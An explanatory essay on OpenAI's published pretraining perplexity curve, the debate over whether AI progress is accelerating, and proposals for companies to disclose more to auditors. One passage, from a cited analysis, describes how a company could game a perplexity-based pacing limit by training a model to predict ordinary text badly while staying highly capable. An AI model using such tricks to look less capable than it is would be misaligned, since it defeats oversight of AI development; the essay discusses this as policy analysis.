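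In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of progress that companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase, after each model's pretraining (the main training run) but before later training in skills such as reasoning.

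GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki says a model at about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of pretraining loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. A fall in the logarithm from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

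OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "only in a smaller part to automation", so this is weaker evidence for the proponents than it looks. *gw's Shortform* (2026), another pseudonymous LessWrong post, gives a similar explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model of about March 2026 combined two years of research. The company could then quickly use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime.

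If gw is right, the figures should improve more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. Another year of figures could do much to settle the dispute, provided OpenAI also publishes how much computing power each model used. Without that, outsiders could not tell whether an improvement came from better algorithms or larger training runs.

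Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other later training. On OpenAI's version of Epoch's index, by contrast, progress has sped up only slightly. A forecaster who used only one of these measures would badly misjudge recent progress.

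The published figures may also fail to account for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into pieces. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, the curve will flatten even if they keep becoming much more capable, so a flatter curve would not necessarily support the sceptics.

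Pachocki also wants companies to use perplexity to control their pace. They would agree on a limit and not train models beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but consider other limits better, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a company could train a model never to use the letter "Z", and the model could be extremely capable but still predict ordinary text badly. A perplexity limit would give companies a reason to distort their perplexity figures, which would make the figures less useful for measuring acceleration.

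### What else companies could disclose

Anthropic answered OpenAI on 4 December by publishing its own pretraining curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), though Kaplan sees drawbacks in using the curve to set limits. The two companies use different data, so outsiders can compare changes within each company more reliably than scores between them.

Anthropic could do more to settle the argument by releasing the evidence it removed from METR's report, especially on what caused the acceleration. Scores for unreleased models, with the dates they finished training, would let outsiders test, without waiting for public releases, whether the pace is still rising.

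In their paper on recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The spending breakdown would improve estimates of the returns to research and show whether computing power for experiments explains the recent acceleration, as Tadepalli suspects.

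Companies don't have to publish all of this. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors, which would keep commercial secrets from competitors. They say existing reporting rules either don't cover AI research inside companies well enough or don't specify what to report. Voluntary access is growing. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI will now also allow some form of embedded evaluators.

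Forecasts made inside the companies would also help. Anthropic gave METR projections of how its future models would perform, according to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. If Anthropic gave such projections to an auditor before each training run, the auditor could later report whether the models had beaten them. If models repeatedly beat the projections while computing power grew as planned, sceptics would find that hard to explain.
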